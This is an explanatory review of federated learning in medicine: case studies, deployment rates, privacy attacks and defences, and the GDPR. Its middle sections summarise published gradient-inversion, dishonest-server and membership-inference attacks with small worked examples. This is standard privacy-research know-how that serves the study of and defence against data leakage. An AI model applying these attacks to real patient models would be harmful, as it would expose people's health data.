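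The researchers compared EXAM with models that each institution had trained alone. On each institution's own patients, the local models had an average AUC of 0.795 for the 24-hour prediction, against 0.920 for EXAM. On patients from all the institutions, the local models' average fell to 0.667, while EXAM's stayed at 0.920. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 16 and 38 per cent, which are relative increases. The absolute increases in AUC are 0.125 and 0.253.

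These are large gains, but some of the local models were easy to beat. One institution had mostly mild cases, so its own model was trained on very few severe ones. A small hospital could instead have used a larger hospital's model, but EXAM also beat the models trained on bigger datasets in the Boston area. Nobody trained a pooled model, so the study cannot show whether federated training performed worse than pooling would have.

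The number of cases at an institution only partly explained how well its local model worked elsewhere (the correlation was 0.43 for the 24-hour prediction), which fits the earlier finding that the variety of training data matters as well as the volume.

EXAM was also tested externally at three Massachusetts hospitals that took no part in training. Its AUC there was 0.944 for predictions at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours, better than its average at the training sites. However, five of the training hospitals belonged to the Mass General Brigham group, whose ethics board also covered the three test hospitals. The test hospitals' patients differed from those at the training sites, but a test in a country with no training site would have been harder. The training labels recorded the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic doctors often gave oxygen as a precaution, so the model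 may partly predict doctors' habits in 2020.

### The brain-tumour federation: 71 sites

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) studied a harder task at more sites in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer that affects about three people in 100,000 a year, so no single hospital sees many cases. The researchers trained a model on brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model had to outline three regions: the actively growing part of the tumour, the core that a surgeon would remove, and the whole tumour including the swelling around it.

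Pati and colleagues scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient. If A is the region the model marks and B is the region an expert marks, then

Dice = 2 × (overlap of A and B) / (size of A + size of B)

so a perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

Training began from a public model built on 231 patients from 16 sites, which scored 0.62 for the surgical core. The final federated model improved on that by 33 per cent, to roughly 0.82. It improved by 27 per cent for the growing part of the tumour. For the whole tumour, the reported gain is 16 per cent in the results section and 23 per cent in the abstract. The improvement carried over to six sites that had contributed nothing to training, where the gains were 15 per cent for the growing part, 27 per cent for the core and 16 per cent for the whole tumour.

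Pati and colleagues compared a model trained on data from 231 patients with one trained on 27 times as many. The result shows that more data helped, and federated learning provided access to those data, but it does not measure how well federated training performs relative to pooling. For that, they rely on earlier simulations of the same task, in which the two methods performed almost identically.

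Expanding an already large federation may bring little benefit. An intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites performed so well that going to 71 sites brought no statistically significant gain on unseen data. Its errors were already no larger than the differences between human experts, which leaves little room for measurable progress.

The researchers also had the four largest sites each train a model alone, starting from the public model, and combined the four models' predictions. On average, the final federated model was not significantly better than this combination. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaborating. An equally fair reading is that four large hospitals exchanging finished models once, without rounds of averaging, did about as well as 71 hospitals training together. The test used only 154 patients, so it could have missed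 a modest difference.

### MELLODDY: trade secrets instead of patients

Federated learning also appeals to companies that want to protect trade secrets rather than personal data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a project that brought together ten competing drug companies from 2019 to 2022. Each held decades of laboratory tests showing how candidate molecules behave. Few of the results had patent protection, so the companies would not show them to each other.

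The companies also wanted to hide which tests they ran, since a list of tests reveals what diseases a company is working on. MELLODDY therefore split the network in two. All ten companies jointly trained the first layers, which learned general features of molecules. Each company kept its own final layers, which turned those features into predictions for its own tests and never left the company. A cryptographic protocol let the server add up the ten updates without access to any individual update. The team rejected differential privacy, a stronger safeguard, because it reduced accuracy too much.

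*MELLODDY* (2022), which covers more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, reports that every company's models improved. The improvements were small. A 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports that they closed 4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for models that sort molecules into active and inactive, and 2 per cent for models that predict a numerical value. Closing 4 per cent of the gap would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.712. The gains were markedly larger for predictions about safety and about how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The models could also make confident predictions about more molecules than before.

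Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, which took part, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies contributing a lot of data benefited little, while smaller contributors benefited more. Compensating the large contributors was also hard, because a protocol that hides each company's update also hides how useful it was.

Amsen describes two successors. Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives outside companies access to Lilly's models in return for training on their data, and had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants. FAITE, which deals with antibodies and similar drugs, is running a pilot with five companies. Federated learning can only share the variety already present in the participants' data. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them, because existing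 records cover too narrow a range of molecules.

### When one participant is far larger

In July 2026 Mo, Smits and colleagues (a Dutch team) reported a live federation of two cohorts, groups of volunteers whose health researchers follow for years. In *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction*, they trained a small network to predict a first stroke, heart attack or heart failure within ten years from twelve facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They measured its performance with the C-statistic, the probability that, of two people, the one who falls ill first had the higher predicted risk. It is similar to the AUC but takes timing into account.

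| | Lifelines | Rotterdam Study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 148,230 | 10,155 |
| Median age | 44 | 63 |
| People who fell ill | 3,907 (2.6 per cent) | 1,338 (13.2 per cent) |
| Source of the diagnoses | questionnaires | hospital and doctors' records |
| C-statistic, local model | 0.783 | 0.728 |
| C-statistic, federated model | 0.787 | 0.739 |

Both cohorts gained, the smaller one more, but the margins of error overlap in each case. Mo and colleagues did not train a pooled model or test at a third site. The most useful result is that a large cohort with vague, self-reported diagnoses could still help a small one with accurate records.

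Because the weights were set by the number of records, Lifelines had about 94 per cent of the influence on each average and Rotterdam 6 per cent. Rotterdam's score rose quickly, peaked at about 0.740 around the twelfth of 20 rounds and then fell very slightly, while the Lifelines score was still climbing at the end. Mo and colleagues suspect that Rotterdam's score fell because the larger cohort's influence grew as the rounds went on. Rotterdam could avoid the drop by keeping the model from its best round.

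In this case, the number of participants may be the wrong basis for the weights. The network's loss has one term for each person who falls ill, and Rotterdam supplied about 26 per cent of those people. A pooled model trained with the same loss would therefore have given Rotterdam roughly a quarter of the influence instead of a sixteenth. Weighting the average by the number of illnesses would bring federated training closer to pooling. Mo and colleagues suggest trying weights that reflect more than cohort size.

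*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared local and federated models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients. Federation raised the average AUC of a neural network by 0.060 and of a method based on decision trees by 0.053. It raised the AUC of logistic regression, a simple formula, by only 0.002, probably because even a small hospital has enough patients to fit its few parameters. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, which matches what the pooled studies suggested for the German and Spanish hospitals.

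### Why a federated model can fall behind a pooled one

Several technical problems affect federated training but not pooling, including the client drift described in the previous section. Drift is probably worse with few participants. With 25 hospitals, many of the individual errors cancel in the average, but with three, a single unusual hospital can move the result a long way. Having few sites also limits a pooled model, because there is less variety to learn from, but it does not cause drift.

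Differences between hospitals' images can cause problems for federated image models, many of which contain batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network using the average and spread of the images in the current batch. If French X-rays are darker than Spanish ones, each hospital's layers adjust to different averages, and the combined layers may suit neither hospital. A central server can avoid most of this by mixing images from all the hospitals in every batch. Dayan and colleagues found that EXAM worked best when they froze the part of the network that reads X-rays, which they had trained beforehand on a public collection, and let the hospitals train only the rest. As a result, the frozen part learned nothing from the 20 institutions' own images.

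Larger models add to the difficulty. A hospital with 1,000 images can fit a very large network to them almost perfectly in a few passes over the data, after which its updates mostly reflect chance patterns in those images. Larger models also require more communication. The 10-million-parameter model in the previous section needed 8 gigabytes of traffic per hospital for 100 rounds, while a language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 5.6 terabytes. Most hospitals also do not own computers that could train a model of that size.

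Language models can nevertheless learn this way. Google's researchers reported in 2018 that a small next-word model trained on people's phones predicted words better than one trained on a server, because the text on the phones was more representative than the company's logs. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained larger models on public web text using a variant of federated averaging. Models trained across eight groups of machines performed as well as models trained on machines that synchronised at every step, and the groups exchanged 500 times less data. However, the groups stood in for data centres, and the text was not private.

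Federated training on private text usually starts from a public model and updates only a small set of added parameters, often less than 1 per cent of the total, which keeps network traffic manageable. In *OpenFedLLM* (2024), Ye and colleagues adapted a 7-billion-parameter model with seven federated methods, all of which beat training on one participant's data alone. Such models remain largely untested against pooled ones on real patient notes from several hospitals.

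### How many federated studies reach real institutions

The previous section's figure of about 5 per cent comes from a review of 612 studies, according to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), so about 32 involved real use. Later reviews found somewhat higher shares. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites one in which 10 of 107 health studies reported a real deployment, and *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* puts the share at 13 per cent.

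*Federated learning in cancer imaging* (October 2026) gives the most detailed count of how studies trained and tested their models. Of its 68 studies, six trained across separate institutions, half divided a dataset artificially, and only 12 tested the model on outside data. Heart research does better, perhaps because it has long-established cohorts. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a June 2026 review, found that 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites, though only six tested at a site left out of training or on other outside data.

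Even these numbers can overstate how widely federated learning has been deployed. RACOON, a German network, has installed federated software at all 38 of the country's university hospitals and holds more than 14,000 CT datasets, but its published federated training used 582 scans from six sites. CODA, a network of eight hospitals with 1.09 million patients, has run federated statistics on real records at three of them, but it demonstrated federated learning only in a simulation. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* cites both cases and calls the brain-tumour federation the clear exception. "Deployment" in such counts also usually means that training ran at real hospitals, not that doctors use the model. No regulator had approved EXAM, for example, when Dayan and colleagues published it.

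*Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a six-level scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, that runs from pure simulation to routine operation. Researchers would have to state their study's level in the abstract.

Federated models usually beat local ones once training starts, so technical problems do not explain why so few projects get this far. Legal and organisational obstacles arise before training. Zhang and colleagues had their platform running while full training on the hospitals' own records still awaited approvals. By September 2026 the platform had completed one live training run, between two sites. Pirmani and colleagues observe that projects often stall because participants do not know where to begin, and they list 11 professional roles that a health project may need, from data stewards to legal advisers. Software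 is also a problem, more because of upkeep than mathematics. In the review of 107 studies, 78 had built their own system and 13 had used an open-source one. Four of the eight open-source engines assessed in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* are no longer viable projects.

EXAM was an exception. Its organisers recruited the first institutions in March 2020 and released the model by the end of October. It was an emergency, and most of the ethics boards waived patients' consent. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* warns that such haste also led to shortcuts on fairness and oversight. Outside the emergency, Mo and colleagues trained on two cohorts in one country under a joint-controller agreement and a data-protection impact assessment. The German, French and Spanish hospitals would probably need the same documents, agreed by lawyers in three countries,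 before training could start.

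## What do model updates and finished models reveal about people?

Federated learning keeps every X-ray in its own hospital, but each hospital calculates its model update from patients' records, and someone who has the update can sometimes reconstruct those records from it. The finished model can also reveal patients' data, whether the hospitals used federated learning or pooled their images on one server. Whether the law treats updates and models as personal data depends partly on how easily someone could extract this information.

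### Recovering a record from an update

The simplest leak takes one division. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. During training, the computer works out g, the rate at which the loss would change if the neuron's result rose slightly. For a patient whose input is x,

gradient for the weight = g · x

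gradient for the bias = g

so dividing the first by the second gives x. Suppose one of the inputs is the patient's age. For a 70-year-old with g = 0.2, the hospital sends 14 and 0.2, and the server divides them to get 70. It can recover every other input to that neuron in the same way.

This calculation fails when the gradient combines more than one patient. If it also covers a 40-year-old with g = 0.3, the hospital sends 14 + 12 = 26 and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing 26 by 0.5 gives 52, which is neither patient's age.

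Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked whole networks by a different route. Their attacker starts with an image of random noise, x′, and calculates the gradient that this image would produce. The attacker then adjusts the pixels step by step to bring that gradient closer to the one the participant sent, which means minimising

‖∇L(x′) − ∇L(x)‖²

where x is the private image. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel and sentences nearly word for word. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random parameters, as they would at the very start of training, and the researchers had altered them to make the calculation smoother. Larger batches took longer to recover.

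### When reconstruction works and when it fails

In early work, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (*Inverting Gradients*, 2020) recovered high-resolution images from trained networks and concluded that averaging over several images or training steps does not protect people.

Later tests were more reassuring, at least for a server that follows the agreed procedure and only studies what it receives. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so the limit is eight times as high for a batch of 64 images as for a single image. They also found that ordinary federated averaging resists the attack, because each participant takes several steps before sending an update. If the German hospital goes through its 1,000 X-rays once in batches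 of 32, its update combines 32 steps, each calculated at different parameter values.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by an honest server, meaning one that follows the training protocol. They gave the attacker every advantage they could within that setting, including a batch of one image and its correct label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image networks. They conclude that an honest server is unlikely to reconstruct images from such networks. This conclusion does not cover attackers who already have a model of what the private images look like. That exception matters for chest X-rays, because they resemble one another and anyone can use large public collections to train such a model.

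A dishonest server can do much more, because it chooses the parameters that the hospitals receive. In the example above, it could set the weight to 1 and the bias to −69, so that the neuron responds only to patients older than 69. The 40-year-old drops out of both sums, and the division gives 70 again. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an attack that recovers rows of a table exactly, even from large batches, and includes an algebraic check that a recovered row belongs to one person. The attack requires participants to send the gradient from a single step over all their data and to accept the server's parameters without checking them.

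Text is also vulnerable. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated a server that inserts a small extra module into the shared model. The server reconstructed between 31 and 44 per cent of text fragments exactly. With one set-up, increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 reduced the share only from 42.1 to 37.3 per cent. This was a worst case, with a small model and no defences. The module added about 1.4 per cent to the number of parameters, and a hospital that compared the model with the agreed version would notice it.

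Given these findings, it matters who runs the server. If the three hospitals trust the operator, train for many steps locally and check each model they receive, the risk to their X-rays is probably low. Tables of patient data call for more caution. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data-protection authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended.

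### Finding out whether somebody was in the training set

Membership inference is an attack on the finished model. The attacker has a person's record and tries to find out whether the developer used it for training. This sometimes works because models tend to give more confident answers for records they were trained on.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training set in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained several imitations of the target model on similar data, so they knew which records each imitation had been trained on. They then trained another model to tell from an imitation's answers whether a record had been in its training set, and used it on the target. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per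 cent for guessing, and it required only queries to the target model.

Recent work on chest X-rays shows how much the result depends on the developer's choices. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) froze a network already trained on X-rays and trained only a small final part, called a head, to recognise diseases. They compared a simple head with a larger one, training both for 30 passes over the data. The attacker had the patients' images and 200 models, each trained on a random half of 10,500 patients.

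| | Simple head | Larger head |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for recognising diseases | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| AUC of the attack | 0.694 | 0.907 |
| Training records detected when 1 in 1,000 others is wrongly flagged | 2.9 per cent | 12.4 per cent |
| Patients whose most exposed image gives an attack AUC of at least 0.9 | 1.4 per cent | 59.6 per cent |

The larger head leaked far more and was no better at recognising diseases, so the extra exposure bought nothing.

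Averages can also hide the people most at risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which *Nature* published in June 2026, reports that attacks on some models were near-perfect for certain patients, even though the average attack on those models was hardly better than guessing. Larger models exposed more patients, and under-represented groups were more exposed. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Moritz Knolle, a doctoral student who worked on the study, says, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." According to TUM (2026), the Munich university where he works, the researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model and to control who can use it.

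Very large training sets offer some protection. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters for their attack. Under normal training conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained one model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital with 1,000 X-rays has to reuse them many times, which is riskier.

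Discovering that a person's data was used to train a model harms them only if it reveals something new about them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that this happens only under strict and often improbable conditions. If a training set covers a whole population, for example, everybody already knows who is in it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the attacker must already have information about the person. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the counterexample of a training set made up of cancer patients, where inclusion alone reveals the diagnosis. An attacker who detected a Spanish patient in the pneumonia model would already have the patient's X-ray and learn only that one of the three hospitals had supplied it. Detecting someone in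 a model trained only on HIV patients would be much more dangerous, because it would reveal their diagnosis.

### What a finished model memorises

A model can also reproduce parts of its training data. The best-known early demonstration is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues (2021). According to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, they generated text with one language model and compared the probability that it and a second model assigned to each passage. If only the first model assigned a passage a high probability, the passage had probably come from that model's training data. Rare and unique sequences were far more likely to be memorised than common ones, which is worrying for clinical notes about unusual patients. Image generators have the same problem, as the earlier example of copied medical scans showed.

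Memorisation can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, studied what happens when a patient returns to a hospital whose model was trained on that patient's old records. For each of four datasets of heart tracings, chest X-rays and health records, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then took each patient's later records and compared the predictions of models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of models that were not.

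Some predictions moved towards the patient's previous state of health. The shift was small on average but sometimes exceeded 70 percentage points, and it could appear more than 25 years after the last training record. When patients came back with a new illness, models trained on their old, healthy records were more likely to miss it. The effect varied greatly with the type of model. On emergency-department records, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) gave significantly changed predictions for 2.25 per cent of later records, against 0.04 per cent for logistic regression.

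This would affect the three hospitals directly, since they would use the model on the population that supplied its images. Replacing names with codes makes the problem harder to solve, because the hospitals then can't easily tell which returning patients to exclude.

### Hiding each hospital's update in a sum

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the updates without having access to any individual update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number and keeps it secret from the server. One hospital adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

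In the earlier example of federated averaging, the parameter changed by −0.2 in Germany, +0.1 in France and +0.2 in Spain. Each hospital first multiplies its change by its weight, which is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. Each pair of hospitals also shares a number. In this example, it is 5.31 for Germany and France, 2.47 for Germany and Spain, and 8.06 for France and Spain.

| Hospital | Weighted change | Random numbers | What the server receives |
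|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.02 | + 5.31 + 2.47 | 7.76 |
| France | +0.03 | − 5.31 + 8.06 | 2.78 |
| Spain | +0.12 | − 2.47 − 8.06 | −10.41 |
| Sum | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The server gets the correct average change, 0.13, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy. In practice, the hospitals use new random numbers for every parameter in every round, and whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original. If a hospital's computer fails midway, its random numbers no longer cancel. The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2016 solves this by giving the other participants pieces of the secrets, which they can use to remove the leftover masks. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) says that secure aggregation would presumably stop eavesdroppers completely.

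The protection is weaker against the participants. Every hospital receives the new average, so if the German and French hospitals share their changes with each other, they can work out the Spanish hospital's 0.12 from the average of 0.13. With 71 hospitals, 70 would have to cooperate to do this.

A dishonest server could also get around the masks. If it sets a neuron to respond to only one patient across all three hospitals, everybody else's gradients for that neuron are zero, so the sum is that one patient's gradient. Secure aggregation also hides a faulty or poisoned update from the developer. It doesn't protect the finished model, which is open to the same membership attacks whether or not the server saw the separate updates.

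### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from a result, including a trained model. It works by adding randomness to the calculation. In the standard definition, which Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García set out, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

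P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here A is the training procedure, and its results are finished models. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any model can become because of one patient's data, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

To see what ε means, set δ to zero and suppose an observer wants to know whether a patient was in the training set. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^ε. Starting from even odds, the observer's confidence can therefore reach at most

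e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

When ε is 1, this is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent. The table also gives the limit for an observer who initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the patient was included.

| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50 per cent | Highest confidence, starting from 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 | 73.1 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 2 | 88.1 per cent | 6.9 per cent |
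| 4 | 98.2 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| 8 | 99.97 per cent | 96.8 per cent |

With differential privacy at ε = 8, an observer could still become nearly certain whether a particular patient's record was used in training, though real attacks usually fall far short of that limit. The guarantee holds even if the observer has every other patient's record. Researchers call ε a privacy budget because the privacy loss adds up each time the same data is used. Two releases with ε = 1 each can together have an ε of 2.

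### Clipping and noise

Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, by changing the gradient step in two ways. They calculate a separate gradient for each patient and shorten any that is longer than a fixed length C. They then add random noise in proportion to C, so that the noise covers the most that any one patient could have contributed. With B patients in the batch and g_k for the gradient of patient k, the step uses

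(1/B) · (sum of g_k · min(1, C/‖g_k‖) + noise)

where the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC. A larger σ gives a smaller ε. Dividing by B shrinks the noise, which is why large batches help.

Staab and colleagues point out that central differential privacy assumes that everybody who handles the data before the noise is added is trustworthy. If the hospitals do not trust the developer's server, each can add enough noise for full protection before sending its update, but the average then includes three full amounts of noise. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each hospital can add a third of the required variance. This reduces the loss of accuracy but relies on the hospitals not working out and removing one another's noise.

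### What the noise costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. The developers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorised continuations, while every other Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some. VaultGemma's accuracy was well below that of a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without noise, and close to that of the 2019 model GPT-2.

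| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The noise does not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. The losses are largest where the model has to recall individual facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that, on science topics, an average of 39.5 per cent of the individual statements in VaultGemma's answers were correct, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3.

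VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than each person, so somebody who appears in many documents has weaker protection. For the same reason, a hospital should set the limit per patient rather than per image.

Protecting privacy takes more noise when the dataset is small. VaultGemma's developers had 13 trillion tokens, and each training step used about one sequence in 25,000. An outsider cannot tell which sequences a step used, which adds protection and reduces the noise needed. The same fraction of the hospitals' 10,000 X-rays is less than one image, so the hospitals would have to use a much larger share of their patients in every step and add more noise to compensate.

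The model can lose much less performance if the hospitals accept a weaker privacy guarantee. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) found that, in medical imaging, even very large values of ε stopped reconstruction attacks with a negligible loss of performance. Such large values give much less assurance against membership inference, as the table for ε = 8 suggests.

### Why rare cases lose most

Noise does the most damage to what a model learns about patients who have few others like them. Suppose the German hospital uses all 1,000 images in every step, 20 of them show pneumonia, and σ is 10. After clipping, the 20 ill patients can together move the parameters by at most 20C, and the 980 healthy ones by up to 980C. The noise, at 10C, is half the ill patients' maximum but only about 1 per cent of the healthy patients' maximum. Clipping makes this worse, because unusual patients tend to produce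 long gradients. It shortens a gradient of length 10C by nine tenths but may leave a typical patient's gradient unchanged.

The hospitals wanted one another's data partly for these rare cases. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that when many cases are rare, a model has to memorise some individual records to reach its best accuracy. Differential privacy limits this memorisation.

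Experiments suggest that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups, though the size of the effect varies. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, found large differences. A model that classified faces by gender, for instance, lost much more accuracy on black faces than on white ones. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024), by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, found a milder effect in more than 190,000 chest X-rays. Private training lowered accuracy but largely did not widen the gaps by age or sex, although accuracy seemed to fall more for difficult diagnoses.

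Sharing the work between hospitals partly solves this problem. If 2 per cent of all 10,000 patients are ill, their combined contribution to the update can reach 200C, and noise of 10C is only 5 per cent of that. This works only if the hospitals add the noise once, to the total, using a trusted server or secure aggregation.

Another remedy is to train fewer parameters, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number. The simple head in Askari and Golnari's experiments has roughly 11,000 parameters and the larger one about 400,000, so the same σ would produce about six times as much noise in the larger head. The hospitals could start from a network trained on public X-rays and fit only a simple head with differential privacy. The guarantee would cover their own patients but not the people in the public collection.

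Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García instead vary the noise between participants, setting each one's ε according to how easily somebody could re-identify its patients. In a simulation with medical records split by country among ten participants, this produced smaller errors than using a single ε for everybody. However, the method may not help the rarest patients, because they are easier to re-identify and a hospital that treats many of them could end up with more noise.

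## Does the GDPR still apply to federated training and to the trained model?

The GDPR applies to federated training, because every hospital processes its patients' data when it trains on their X-rays. The updates the hospitals send are often personal data too. The finished model can fall outside the GDPR only if its developer can show that nobody could realistically get a patient's data out of it.

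### Training inside the hospital

Calculating a gradient from a patient's X-ray uses personal data, even if the image never leaves the building. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data-protection authority make this point in their joint TechDispatch of June 2025. Each participant must still have a legal basis, inform the people concerned, limit the data to what is necessary and keep them secure. The Spanish hospital therefore needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception for its 6,000 images, just as it would for pooling. It also trains on the same number of images, so the question of how many are necessary remains. The hospitals do avoid handing over the images, which would create a second copy to protect and transfer patient files to the United States.

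National law can make the first step easier. The Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, advised two healthcare providers on the heart-failure pilot described in the previous section. It interpreted the purposes listed in Swedish health law as changing with technology, and concluded in March 2023 that the providers probably had a legal basis for training on their own patients' records. A hospital in Germany or France cannot rely on that interpretation. IMY also did not examine data minimisation or what the providers had to tell patients.

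Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026), in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on federated networks for health data. One called the appeal of keeping data in place "a conversation about comfort". Another described an ethics approval stating that AI developers would not access the data, which became an obstacle when the developers needed to move some data temporarily and wanted to look at samples. The three hospitals would do better to tell their ethics committees exactly what each party can see. They would also have to stay within their approvals, since Zhang and colleagues point out that local training for an unapproved purpose, or after an approval has expired, is unauthorised processing.

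### Are the updates personal data, and for whom?

An update is personal data for a recipient who could use it to learn something about an identifiable patient. The EDPS and the Spanish authority want the controller to decide case by case whether updates are personal data when it designs the system, and warn against assuming that they are anonymous. They also think reconstructing training data from updates will often be impossible.

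After the Court of Justice's SRB ruling, whether an update is personal data can depend on who holds it. The German hospital has the images, the names and the update, so it should treat the update as personal data. The developer would have to reconstruct an image and then identify the patient, which is hard if it has no X-rays with names attached. The French hospital may be better placed to identify patients, because some German patients may have moved to France and had another X-ray there. It could test whether those patients were in the German training set.

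IMY found that either Swedish provider could obtain personal data about the other's patients through membership inference or similar attacks, though this would be "cumbersome". It therefore treated combining the local models as disclosing personal data. Patient data are generally secret in Sweden, and IMY did not assess whether any law overrode that secrecy. IMY limited its conclusion to this one project. Its assessment also came before the SRB ruling and before the studies that found reconstruction harder than researchers had feared, so a regulator might weigh the same facts differently now.

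Legal scholars disagree as well. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviews 56 publications. Some scholars argue that local models are anonymous because the coordinator never has the training data and several processing steps separate the parameters from any patient. Others reply that each participant's records leave a kind of fingerprint in its parameters, which an attacker can exploit. Brauneck and colleagues think local models are not anonymous unless the hospitals add both differential privacy and secure aggregation or a similar protocol. Only six of the 56 publications connected the legal questions with the technical ones.

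Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, propose a simpler rule for projects that regulators supervise. Unless the local records are anonymous, everyone would treat the updates as personal data, even if tests show a low risk. They argue that the risk is rarely zero because attacks keep improving. The rule would save hospitals a difficult assessment, but it requires more certainty than the "reasonably likely" test. It would also give hospitals no legal benefit for adding noise to their updates.

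Real projects have tended to be cautious. According to *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, a European pilot treated its exchanged results as pseudonymised and signed agreements like those for a multi-centre clinical trial. *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* (2026) describes a network whose hospitals instead analyse anonymised records locally and withhold any result based on fewer than ten people. This approach works for counts and averages, but X-rays are much harder to anonymise.

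If the updates are personal data for the American developer, sending them to its server is an international transfer, and the rules described earlier for images apply. The hospitals could reduce the problem by adding up the updates on a server in the EU, as long as nobody logs in to it from outside the EU.

### The motivated intruder test

*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to judge the risk by running a "motivated intruder" test at each stage of a project. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody and can search the internet, consult public records and ask questions, but normally has no inside knowledge or hacking skills.

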